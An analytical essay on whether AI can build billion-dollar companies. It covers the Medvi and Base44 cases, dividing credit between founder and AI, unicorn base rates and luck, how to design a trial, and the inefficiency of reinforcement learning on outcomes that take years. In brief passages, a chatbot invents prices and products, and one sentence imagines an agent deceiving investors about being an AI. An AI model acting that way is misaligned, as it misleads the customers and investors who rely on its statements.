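Even if the money is real, a company's number of employees is a poor guide to how much of it came from AI. Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for roughly $1 billion in 2012, and WhatsApp had about 55 when Facebook agreed in 2014 to pay up to $19 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*). Neither company had anything like today's language models. J.P. Eggers, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, told Nolan that the average size of companies in their first year has been falling for twenty years. Part of the reason is that founders can hire outside contractors for marketing, legal work and design, and contractors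 don't show up in the headcount.

People in Silicon Valley have been waiting for some time for a one-person billion-dollar company. Fortune (2024) called it the apex of the industry's founder myth, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he and other technology executives had a bet on when the first one would appear.

In April 2026 Altman thought he might have won. The company was Medvi, which sells GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, the class that includes Ozempic, online. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives the fullest account. Matthew Gallagher, whose only employee is his brother, started Medvi from his house in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. In 2025 it had sales of $401 million and a net profit of $65 million, figures the Times checked against the company's financial records.

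The $1.8 billion in the headline is a forecast of sales for 2026. Medvi has never raised outside money, so it has no valuation. Gallagher said it was taking in more than $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year, so the forecast depended on much more growth. A billion-dollar valuation would be about 15 times Medvi's 2025 profit, which isn't outlandish for a company growing so fast, but a buyer would want to know how long the sales could last.

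In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced warning letters to 30 telehealth companies over their marketing of compounded GLP-1 drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the FDA has not approved. Venable's *FDA's Latest GLP 1 Crackdown* (2026) explains that the agency objected to claims implying that the compounded drugs were equivalent to approved ones, and to branding that hid who had made them. Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among the recipients. A warning letter is an accusation, not a court's finding. The Times itself reported that Medvi's first website showed before-and-after photographs from around the web with the faces changed, and media logos that made it look as if news organisations had covered the company when it had only advertised with them. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* called the Times article "fawning".

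AI did a lot of the work at Medvi. It wrote the software and the website text, made images and videos for the advertisements, answered customers and analysed the company's performance. But the customer-service chatbot invented prices, which Gallagher honoured, and offered hair-loss drugs that Medvi didn't sell. When customers asked for a human, the chatbot put them through to his mobile phone, and he took more than 1,000 calls.

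Two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, supplied the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. Gallagher later brought in a law firm, an accounting firm, advertising agencies and two contract engineers. So the "two-person company" has two people on its payroll but relies on many others elsewhere, including everyone who writes or fills a prescription. Marcus objects in *The back story behind the first "$1.8 Billion" dollar "AI Company"* that AI isn't the only thing behind Medvi, and he is clearly right on the Times's own evidence.

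Gallagher did better with AI than at his previous company, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from other changes. At the previous company, he hired 60 people to sell wristwatches by subscription and never made a profit. With AI and almost no staff, he made $65 million in a year. He had also switched from watches to a drug that millions of Americans wanted, rented a ready-made medical service, and gained several more years of experience.

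Even with better records, there would be a deeper difficulty in dividing credit between the founder and the AI. Suppose a founder working without AI would build a company worth $10 million, the AI without the founder would build nothing, and together they build one worth $1 billion. Removing the AI would eliminate $990 million of that value, and removing the founder would eliminate all of it. If each is credited with the value that would be lost without it, the total is $1.99 billion, almost twice what the company is worth.

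Game theory has a standard way of dividing the credit, called the Shapley value after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It averages what each partner adds across every possible order of joining. The AI adds $990 million if the founder joins first and nothing if the AI does, so its share is $495 million and the founder's is $505 million. The method is fair in a precise sense, but it requires knowing what each partner would have achieved alone, which nobody knows for a real company.

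Anyone could buy the tools Gallagher used, among them ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney. They may be why a company like Medvi became possible, but they can't explain why it succeeded when other people with the same subscriptions didn't. That difference has to come from the founder, the suppliers, the timing or luck.

A smaller company, Base44, shows which work still needed a person. Its founder, Maor Shlomo, had spent seven years building a data business with more than 100 employees when he decided to try building a company with none. Base44 lets people make software by describing what they want. Wix bought it for $80 million in June 2025, four months after its launch. Shlomo had AI agents sort user feedback, test the software and write marketing posts about new features. He shut down his customer-support bot after two weeks because he needed to read the complaints himself. For months he set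 an alarm every two or three hours at night to check that the servers were running. He told Nolan that he sold because he was "a product person" and needed help with marketing to grow further.

Shlomo's case is strong evidence that AI can greatly extend what an experienced founder can do, but weak evidence that it can replace one. Eggers saw something similar when he had business students try to build start-ups with AI agents. The agents were good at individual tasks, but without specialists present, the students were "taking it on faith" that the work was sound. A company that passes Fridman's test with a person in charge will need the same kind of task-by-task scrutiny before anyone can say what the AI did.

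### What if the AI isn't allowed to try?

Failure can mislead as well, because an AI agent might have all the commercial skill it needs and still fail because the law doesn't recognise it. Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, requires every company director to be a "natural person", meaning a human. American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before opening an account for it. An AI can't own shares or be sued, so an investor who lends it money has nobody to pursue if the money disappears.

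In a small dispute decided in 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about a discount. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal's rule is clearly right for customers. It also means that a careful company will not let an agent make large promises on its own, however good the agent is at negotiating.

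A defender of the test can answer that getting around such obstacles is part of a founder's job. No founder starts with a bank's trust. Gallagher couldn't legally prescribe the drugs he sold, but nobody counts that as a failure, because he found companies that had doctors. An AI could find a person to act as director, open the account and sign the contracts. Fridman's version of the test allows human staff, and Suleyman's lets people do the banking and paperwork.

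This is a good reply to most of the list. If suppliers stop answering an agent because its emails contradict one another, the fault is the agent's. If it can't explain its business well enough for an investor to take an interest, that is a failure of a skill the test is supposed to measure. The reply is weaker where no amount of skill would help. An investor may refuse to back any AI on principle, just as some investors have turned down founders because of their sex or their accent, and nobody sensible concludes that those founders lacked ability. And an agent can't persuade the state of Delaware that it is a human being. (It might persuade an investor, by hiding what it is, but that would be another valuation obtained by deception.)

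Hiring a human director satisfies the registry, but we again can't easily tell how much of the company's success is due to the AI. The director is legally answerable for the company, so she has good reason to read the contracts, question the prices and stop the agent from making bad decisions. The more often she is right, the weaker the company's success is as evidence of the AI's ability. Directors in Delaware also have a duty to inform themselves and oversee the business, so she would be neglecting her job if she let the AI run the company alone.

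## How many companies would it take to tell skill from luck?

Even if an AI ran a company without human intervention and the company is worth a billion dollars by any measure, the AI could have been lucky. To judge how lucky, we need to know how often comparable companies get that far anyway and how many AI-run companies tried.

### How often does a start-up reach a billion dollars?

Between one and three in a hundred start-ups that have already raised money from an investor become "unicorns", private companies valued at $1 billion or more. CB Insights, a firm that tracks private companies, has counted both companies raising any first early-stage money and those raising a seed round, usually a start-up's first sizeable outside investment. State of European Tech (2020) published a similar count by the data firm Dealroom. Othman and Speiser (2021), in *What Percentage of AngelList Seed-Stage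 Startups Become Unicorns?*, used deals made through the investing platform AngelList. Walker (2026), in *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes*, used records from Carta, which makes software that start-ups use to track their shares.

| Source | Companies covered | Share that reached $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| CB Insights | 1,450 with first early-stage funding in 2008 | 1.1% |
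| CB Insights | Those with a first seed round in 2008–2010 | 0.9% |
| State of European Tech | 1,064 with seed funding | 1.2% |
| Othman and Speiser | More than 2,600 seed-stage investments since 2013 | About 2.5% (estimate) |
| Walker | 5,700 with seed rounds in 2016–2020 | 2.6% |

The last two rates are more than double the others, but founders probably didn't become twice as good. Many of the start-ups in the newer counts were raising money during the boom of 2021, when investors put $341 billion into billion-dollar companies, up from $160 billion the year before, according to Granda and colleagues. Walker also uses each company's highest valuation since its seed round, so a company that later collapsed still counts as a success. Counting too early lowers the rate. In CB Insights' first count, only 0.15% of the companies first funded in 2014 had reached a billion-dollar valuation, because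 hardly any had had time.

All five rates describe companies that investors had already picked. Most new businesses never raise a seed round, and their chance of reaching a billion dollars must be far lower. An agent that anyone can set up for the price of a subscription should be compared with those businesses until somebody funds it.

Start-ups have historically taken about seven years to reach a billion dollars. For AI companies the average is now 4.7 years, Fortune (2026) reported from a study by the venture firm Antler. Europe shows the same trend. Nolan (2026), in *AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status*, reported an analysis by the venture firm Accel of 86 companies in Europe and Israel that had passed the mark since 2023. A fifth of them did it within two years of their founding, compared with 5% in earlier years. (The article's summary line turns this into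 one in five European start-ups, which would be a very different world.)

The speed-up is probably real, but the 4.7-year average makes it look larger than it is. The average includes only companies that have already reached a billion dollars, and many AI companies are young. Suppose a group of companies start at the same time, and half take three years to reach a billion dollars while the other half take nine. The average measured after five years will be three years, although the average for the whole group is six.

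### One success in a hundred thousand attempts

Huang told Fridman that 100,000 agents had no chance of building Nvidia. Suppose people really did set 100,000 agents to work on building companies, and that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a billion dollars. Both numbers are assumptions. The second is about a hundredth of the rate for funded start-ups, so each agent is close to hopeless. The chance that all of them fail is

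(1 − 1/10,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. At least one success is almost certain, and the expected number is ten.

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding by luck, the chance of at least one success is 63% with 10,000 attempts and 1% with 100. A newspaper profile of the winning agent could be identical in both cases, though the success would be remarkable with 100 attempts and unremarkable with 10,000. Readers can't tell how many attempts were made, because people whose agents fail have little reason to announce it.

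A single attempt that somebody announces beforehand is much more informative. Assume that a skilled founder succeeds 10% of the time and an ordinary one 1% of the time. The rule for updating a belief is

new odds of skill = old odds × (chance of this result if skilled ÷ chance if ordinary)

A success multiplies the odds that the founder was skilled by 10 ÷ 1 = 10. Someone who began with a 10% belief in the founder's skill (odds of 1 to 9) should end at 10 to 9, or 53%. A failure multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 99, or about 0.91, which lowers the same 10% belief to 9.2%. About 24 failures in a row would cancel out one success. People who treat one failed AI business as proof that AI can't do business are making a bigger mistake than people who get excited about one registered success.

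*Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) points out that the ratio of the two chances matters here, not the gap between them. If skilled founders succeeded 60% of the time and ordinary ones 51%, the gap would still be nine percentage points, but a success would raise the odds that a founder is skilled by less than a fifth.

The tenfold jump in the odds disappears when the winner is one of an unknown number of agents. If a better model's agents each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, ten times the chance assumed before, a hundred thousand of them would also almost certainly produce at least one winner. Since both models almost always produce a winner, learning that there is one hardly changes the odds. If people knew how many agents had tried, the number of winners would be very informative, because the better model should produce about 100 and the worse one about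 ten.

Having more competitors also favours risk-taking. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which many firms compete to come first. As the number of competitors grows, a firm's chance of winning depends less on its average performance and more on the spread of its results, until the likely winner is the firm that takes the biggest risks. An agent that builds a billion-dollar company once in 10,000 attempts and goes bankrupt in the rest would eventually pass Fridman's test if enough people ran it, but an agent that reliably builds $5 million businesses never would.

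### How much of a big success is luck?

Nobody can rerun the economy to see whether the same companies win again, but three researchers did something similar with pop songs. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split them at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

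In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among visitors who couldn't see the download counts. A song's share of the downloads also varied more between worlds than between groups of visitors who couldn't see the counts. Both effects grew in a second experiment, in which the site listed the songs in order of popularity.

Quality still mattered. The researchers measured it by how well a song did among people choosing alone. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' share of downloads was also the hardest to predict, because a good song might get a respectable share in one world and a far larger one in another.

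Companies differ from songs because a start-up can fix its product, and its customers will notice if it doesn't work. But investors watch other investors, and buyers feel safer with a product that others already use. Salganik and colleagues expected such influence to be far stronger in real markets than on their website. There is also some evidence that this influence has limits. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment, with 12,207 participants, in which researchers inverted the popularity ranking and showed visitors the false version. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal didn't take hold across the market as a whole. So a runaway success is fairly good evidence that a product isn't terrible, but much weaker evidence that it is better than other good products.

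Extreme success can even indicate less skill than moderate success. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 how this happens when early success makes later success more likely. In a made-up example, a company's value in steady markets depends on the founder's skill, and the best founders reach $300 million. In runaway markets, a coin toss in the first month decides which company everyone chooses, and the winner reaches a billion. Every billion-dollar founder then comes from a runaway market and has only average skill, while the founders who reach $300 million are the most skilled.

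Real markets are more complicated, but the result holds whenever the strength of feedback varies much more than skill does. In Denrell's summary, firms with moderately high performance then have the highest expected skill. Liu and Tsay give an example from 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single.

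This result depends on particular conditions, and Liu and Tsay also describe a model in which expected skill merely levels off near the top. But it bears directly on Huang's answer, because the app he imagined, which billions of people buy and then drop, is the kind of hit in which feedback plays the largest part. Spending six years building a $200 million business in industrial valves would probably be better evidence of an agent's skill, even though the agent would fail the billion-dollar test.

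The order of successes and failures also matters. Denrell and colleagues work through a case with equal numbers of high-quality and low-quality founders. In the first round, 60% of the high-quality founders and 40% of the low-quality ones succeed. Success brings money and attention, which help both groups, so the founders who succeeded have success rates of 70% and 59.5% in the next round. Those who failed have fewer resources, and their rates fall to 50% and 20%. A founder who succeeds twice has a 64% chance of being high-quality, and one who fails and then succeeds has almost the same chance, 63%. If only 5% of low-quality founders succeeded after a failure, instead of 20%, a founder who failed and then succeeded would have an 87% chance of being high-quality.

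They found the same pattern in the music data, where songs that started badly were of higher quality than early favourites that ended with the same market share. By this reasoning, an AI that rescued a company nobody would fund could be more impressive than one whose company investors had funded generously since its launch.

### Do successful founders succeed again?

If success were all luck, founders who had succeeded once would do no better than anyone else the next time. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, using data on 8,753 founders of 3,796 American-style venture-backed companies, most of whom joined between 1986 and 2000. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007, a much lower bar than a billion dollars. After adjusting for industry, year and other differences, they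 estimated that founders with a previous success had a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with 21% for first-time founders and 22% for founders who had failed before.

So something does persist, but seven in ten founders who had succeeded before still failed at the next attempt. The 22% success rate among founders who had failed before is a little odd. If skill were fixed, a previous failure would be mild evidence against a founder, and this group should have done slightly worse than the beginners. Perhaps they had learned something. The data also include only founders who persuaded venture capitalists to back them a second time, which presumably excluded the weakest.

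Much of the founders' repeated success came from a talent for picking the right moment. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had chosen a good industry and year once were more likely to do so again, even after the researchers allowed for differences between industries, which suggests that their timing wasn't just luck.

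Some of the persistence may come from reputation. Engineers, suppliers and customers prefer to deal with founders who have already succeeded, and their help makes the next success more likely even if the first was luck. Gompers and colleagues think both skill and reputation are at work. Both explanations predict their finding that backing from a top venture firm improved the chances of first-time founders and of founders who had failed, but made almost no difference to those who had already succeeded.

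An AI model is easier to test repeatedly than these founders, who took more than five years, on average, to get from one company to the next. A developer can start a hundred copies of a model on the same morning.

### Sizing and pricing a trial

How many copies would be enough? Statisticians commonly design a trial with two error rates in mind. If there is no real difference between the groups, the trial should wrongly report one no more than 5% of the time (the "5% level"). If the difference is as big as the designers suppose, the trial should detect it at least 80% of the time ("80% power"). For success rates p and q, the number of companies in each group is roughly

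n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

where 7.85 comes from the two error rates.

If human founders succeed 1% of the time and the AI 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 companies per group, or 4,600 in all, with about 23 expected successes for the humans and 46 for the AI. With only 100 companies per group, the expected successes would be one for the humans and two for the AI. An AI with twice the humans' success rate would tie with the humans or do worse in about four out of ten trials of that size.

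If the AI succeeds 10% of the time instead, about 100 companies per group will do. The expected result is one success against ten. (The formula is slightly optimistic with so few successes, and a more cautious version gives about 120.)

If each company received $400,000, the median seed round that CB Insights found for its 2008–2010 group, the large trial would cost $1.84 billion and the small one $80 million. Berge of Antler told Fortune that founders can perhaps now do with $100,000 what once took a few million. At $100,000 per company, the trials would cost $460 million and $20 million.

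Even $1.84 billion is less than 3% of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in one funding round in May 2026. The organisers would also own shares in every company, so they might get much of the money back. Finding enough founders could be harder than finding the money. The large trial needs 4,600 companies, but CB Insights counted only 4,018 that raised their first funding in 2014.

These sums assume that each company succeeds or fails independently of the others. Copies of one model are likely to choose similar products and repeat the same mistakes. The standard correction is

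effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

where r is the correlation between any two companies' results. With r at only 0.05, which is again an assumption, 100 companies provide as much information as about 17 independent ones. Giving the agents different industries and countries would help, though it wouldn't stop all of them from underpricing.

### Making the comparison fair

The organisers should enter every attempt in a public register before the company spends anything. Each entry would name the model, the budget, the human help allowed, the deadline and the result that counts as success. A register gives the total number of attempts, which was missing from the 100,000-agent example, and makes it hard for a laboratory to hide its failures or change the criteria for success later.

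They should also assign the capital at random. In Walker's data, 5.6% of the start-ups in the top quarter by seed valuation reached a billion dollars, compared with 0.8% in the bottom quarter. Investors may have recognised the better companies, or the larger investments that usually come with high valuations may have made the companies better. Walker warns that many such factors are mixed together. If agents raised their own seed money, an agent from a famous laboratory might attract five times as much as an unknown human founder, and nobody could separate the effect of the money from that of the model.

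In one design, researchers would collect several hundred applications and draw lots to decide whether each company is run by an AI, a human founder with the same AI tools, or a human founder without them. Every company would receive the same sum. The group of founders with AI tools matters because beating founders who work without AI would not show that an AI can replace a founder. Three groups would cost 50% more than two groups of the same size.

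A test of founding a company should probably let the founders, human or AI, choose their own business ideas. Assigning ideas at random would make the groups more alike, but it would remove the choice of industry and timing, which Gompers and colleagues found to be the best predictor of a founder's later success. The human groups must then start in the same months as the AI group. Otherwise, the group that started at a worse time could look less skilled, as computer founders from 1985 would have if compared with those from 1983.

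Logs of every message, payment and human intervention would let outsiders check who made the important decisions and whether the company had recovered from trouble or had grown only because its market was rising.

Even this trial would fall short of a good drug trial, where doctors can often hide which patients get the drug. Customers and later investors will usually find out that an AI runs a company. If they avoid it, or seek it out as a curiosity, their reaction will affect the result. Assigning the first $400,000 at random wouldn't prevent this, because investors would still choose which companies to offer the next $20 million.

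### The result comes after the model has gone

If the trial begins in January 2027 and the successful companies take 4.7 years on average, they would typically succeed in late 2031, or in 2034 at the older seven-year pace. Companies also take years to reach the intermediate stages. Carta's *It Will Take a Decade Even If Your Startup Succeeds* reports that in 2025 the median start-up was 2.8 years old at its Series A, the round that usually follows the seed, and 6.7 years old at its Series C.

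The organisers could stop after two years, but they would need a much larger trial. If we borrow the European figure and assume that a fifth of the eventual successes arrive by then, the rates to compare fall from 1% and 2% to 0.2% and 0.4%, and the formula gives about 11,700 companies per group. At $400,000 per company, both groups together would cost more than $9 billion.

OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.6 by the following June and GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would replace the tested model eight or nine times before the average successful company reached a billion dollars. If the organisers keep the original model, its companies will soon be competing against rivals that use much better ones, and the developer may stop offering it. If they let the companies upgrade, as any sensible business would, the trial measures a policy of always using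 the best model available rather than the ability of a particular model. Some of the credit for a success in 2031 would then belong to models that didn't exist when the trial began.

A result about that policy could still be useful to an investor or a government, but it would come too late to help anyone decide whether to release the 2027 model.

### What a few successes could still prove

A defender of the company test can fairly say that most of these statistical methods measure how often an AI succeeds, and that some people only want to know whether it can succeed at all. One case is enough for that. When Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, nobody needed to know how many attempts had failed first, because the proof was written in Lean, which checks every step, and a proof can't pass that check by luck.

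A company can become valuable by luck, so the comparison is imperfect. But an AI couldn't answer customers, pay suppliers and keep a plan going for three years by luck alone. If the logs showed an AI doing all of that without help, one success would be enough to show that an AI can do it. It wouldn't show whether the AI was any better than the thousands of competent founders whose companies never took off.

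The defender's other reply is that only small differences require large trials. Suppose half of an AI's companies reached a billion dollars. If a laboratory named ten of them before they opened, in different industries so that they didn't all fail together, at least three would succeed about 95% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, three or more would succeed by luck in about one in 8,800 trials. At the 5.6% rate of Walker's most highly valued start-ups, which may be the fairer comparison for a well-funded AI, this would happen in about one in 64 trials, so the result would still be decent evidence. At $400,000 a company, the trial would cost $4 million, which a laboratory could easily afford if it believed its model was that far ahead of human founders.

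## Why is it hard to train an AI on an outcome that takes years?

A trial with ten companies might show that an AI is far better than human founders, but it would do almost nothing to improve the AI. Training requires hundreds of thousands of results, and the attempts must run in successive batches, because each batch has to come from a model that has already learned from the one before.

### One training update, step by step

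Many developers train their models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced the method for a mathematics model, according to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Older methods trained a second network to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO uses the average score of a group of attempts instead, which takes less computation.

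An update starts with several attempts at the same task, for instance 16 tries at one maths problem. A checker scores each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then works out how each attempt did compared with the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is +3.87 and each failure's is −0.26, so a success affects training more when it is rare.

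Next, the software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. This makes text from the attempts with a positive advantage slightly more likely and text from the others slightly less likely. A cap limits how much any single update can change the model. The adjusted model then makes the next attempts, and the cycle repeats.

One update usually covers many tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes updates of 512 attempts, 16 at each of 32 questions. Training continued past update 8,200, by which point the model had made about 4.2 million attempts. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on an open model for mathematics and web search, reports updates of 384 to 3,072 attempts.

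### Which decision earned the score?

GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt the same advantage. This works tolerably for a maths problem, where only a few steps are critical, but much worse for agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, mentions programming agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If such an agent makes one fatal mistake at turn 3 and then does everything right, the update discourages the dozens of good actions as much as the bad one.

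The errors tend to average out over many attempts, because good actions appear more often in successes than in failures. But tasks with more decisions require more attempts. Zhang roughly estimates that the signal for each action, relative to the noise, is about 100 times weaker in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn task. In some experiments, agents began repeating themselves, apparently because the training signal was too noisy to distinguish useful actions from redundant ones. An agent that made 20 decisions each working day would make 35,000 in seven years of running a company, and they would all receive the same score.

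Patel emphasizes identical starting points because they offer a way around this problem. Suppose the agent halved its price in the second month. If the developer could restore the world to the moment before that decision, it could run the company forward a hundred times at each price. Zhang proves that the difference between the average outcomes of two such sets of runs is an unbiased estimate of what the decision was worth, provided that everything after the decision follows the same rules in both.

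Records of what happened can't replace these reruns. Suppose an agent sets prices on the advice of a salesperson who can sense demand, and the logs record the prices but not the demand the salesperson sensed. The agent cuts prices when demand is weak, raises them when it is strong, and always succeeds. Perhaps raising prices when demand was weak would have been fatal, so cutting is the safer habit. Or perhaps cutting them when demand was strong would have been fatal because the company couldn't have filled the orders, so raising is safer. The logs would be the same in both cases. Zhang uses an abstract version of this example to prove that if records omit something important, no analysis of them can determine even whether a decision helped or hurt.

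### A million companies

A training run might have 1,000 updates with 1,024 attempts each, or about a million attempts in total, which is modest by DeepSeek's standards. In this example, all the attempts within an update run at the same time, and each update has to wait for the one before.

| Task | Cost of one attempt | Length of one attempt | Cost of the run | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
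| Short maths problem | 1 cent | 1 minute | About $10,000 | 17 hours |
| Long software task | 10 cents to $1 | 1 hour | $100,000 to $1 million | 6 weeks |
| Billion-dollar company | $1 million | 7 years | About $1 trillion | 7,000 years |

The costs in the middle row come from a 2025 guess in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. The other figures are assumptions, although seven years is close to the historical average.

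The trillion dollars is a smaller obstacle than the 7,000 years, because the training might earn back the money but could not recover the time. Each update would cost about $1 billion, the size of a large venture fund, spread over seven years. If 1% of the companies succeeded, each update would produce about ten companies, together worth at least $10 billion. Later investors would own a good part of them, but the organisers' share might still cover the cost of the training.

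A 1% success rate also wastes most of the attempts. If every attempt in a group fails, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the chance that a whole group fails as (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the group size. With p at 1% and groups of 16, that is 0.99^16, or about 85%, so about 54 of the 64 groups in each update would contain no success.

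Developers normally avoid this by choosing tasks of moderate difficulty. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that when a model succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time, at least 83% of groups contain both successes and failures, a figure that matches groups of eight. The ZGCM-1 developers also replaced a group whenever all its scores were the same. Generating a new group takes minutes in mathematics, but replacing 16 failed companies would take another seven years.

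Larger groups help up to a point. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested groups of 4 to 128 attempts while holding the total number of attempts fixed. Accuracy generally rose with group size and then fell, and in one set of tests the best size was usually 64. At a 1% success rate, 53% of groups of 64 would still contain no successful attempt.

Information theory gives another way to see the problem. It measures information in bits, where one bit is what you learn from the toss of a fair coin. A success-or-failure result carries, on average,

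−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A company's success or failure provides an average of 1 bit of information if the two are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits if the chance of success is 1%, because failure is already expected. At $1 million per company, each bit then costs about $12 million. The trillion-dollar run would yield at most 83,000 bits, or about ten kilobytes, enough to store roughly 1,700 words of plain text.

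### Ord's comparison with reading text

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, applies this kind of calculation to AI training in general. In pre-training, which comes before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Each token can teach it up to 16 bits at the start and about 3 bits for most of the training. In reinforcement learning, the model gets at most 1 bit per attempt, and only after it has generated the whole attempt. Attempts at hard maths problems were more than 10,000 tokens long at the time, and Ord guesses that a task that takes a person an hour and a half might need a million. At that length, reinforcement learning offers something like a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training.

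Training an agent on the outcome of building a company would be far less efficient. An agent that wrote a million tokens a day for seven years would produce about 2.6 billion tokens and get 0.08 bits of information from the outcome, roughly a hundred billion times less per token than pre-training provides. Even for a project that lasts a month, which is a much easier case, Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman as saying that "one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

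Ord lists several weaknesses in his own argument. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either source. A developer can get more than one bit from an attempt by awarding partial credit, which for a company might mean scoring it on revenue. Bits also differ in value, and whether a plan worked is nearly always worth knowing, unlike the exact wording of most hasty online comments. And reinforcement learning had already produced large gains in mathematics and programming despite its low information rate. Ord's best guess is that it teaches narrow skills in great depth but adds little breadth. DeepMind's Go-playing agent, for example, was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. If he is right, that is a bad sign for company-building, which needs many skills at once.

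Ord also estimates, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much computation when it answers. He starts from a chart that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, 100 times more computation when answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so an equal gain takes twice as many powers of ten.

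Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models use longer answers, but questions the numerical estimate. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, and the slope is based on only a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study of smaller training runs, an improved method produced a slope more than twice as steep as GRPO's. Epoch also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

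Ord's information argument also doesn't, by itself, explain the shallower slope in his other argument. If reinforcement learning were always a million times less informative than pre-training, the curve would shift but its slope would stay the same. If attempts get longer as training proceeds, the information per token keeps falling, which could explain part of the shallower slope. Ord's information argument is stronger than his 10,000-fold figure, which came from early models and may well be out of date. For a company, neither Ord's figure nor Epoch's matters as much as the time it takes to see results, because cheaper computation doesn't make a customer's annual contract end any sooner.

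### Cotra's effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had built the problem of slow feedback into a forecast in 2020. Her report, usually called Biological Anchors, estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train an AI that could transform the economy. It introduced the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience a model must process, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. In simplified form:

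training computation = computation per second of experience × number of samples × effective horizon length

The horizon for predicting the next word is about a second. Seven years is about 220 million seconds, so training an AI on companies with no feedback until the seven years are up would take about 220 million times as much computation. Cotra didn't know which horizon applied to transformative AI, so she tried a range from seconds to years. Her main forecast put transformative AI in the 2050s.

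Cotra's forecast now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, attributes the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra, and later Tom Davidson in his own model, projected that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. With the newer numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030.

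The forecast's horizons proved slightly more accurate than its date. The evaluator METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, and by February 2026 models had passed tasks lasting seconds and hours and were approaching those lasting a day. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the "seconds" assumption was too short, but that "years" was probably too long, because people can split most projects into shorter pieces. It also says the choice hardly affected the forecast, since the high and low assumptions cancelled out in the average. That is fair for the average, but the choice clearly matters for any one task, since a factor of 220 million accounts for eight of the twelve powers of ten that the forecast had to cover.

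METR's results are also weaker evidence about companies than they seem, because METR measures the length of a task by the time a human would need. An AI may finish a day's programming in an hour, and the developer can score the work immediately. Customers and competitors don't speed up in the same way when an agent works faster.

### Do longer tasks need more attempts in theory?

Longer tasks don't always take more attempts to learn. In 2018 the computer scientists Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal asked whether they do in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, where the numbers of situations and possible actions are fixed. To make tasks of different lengths comparable, they limited the total reward for an attempt to 1. They conjectured that the number of attempts has to grow polynomially with the number of steps. For instance, doubling the steps could double the attempts.

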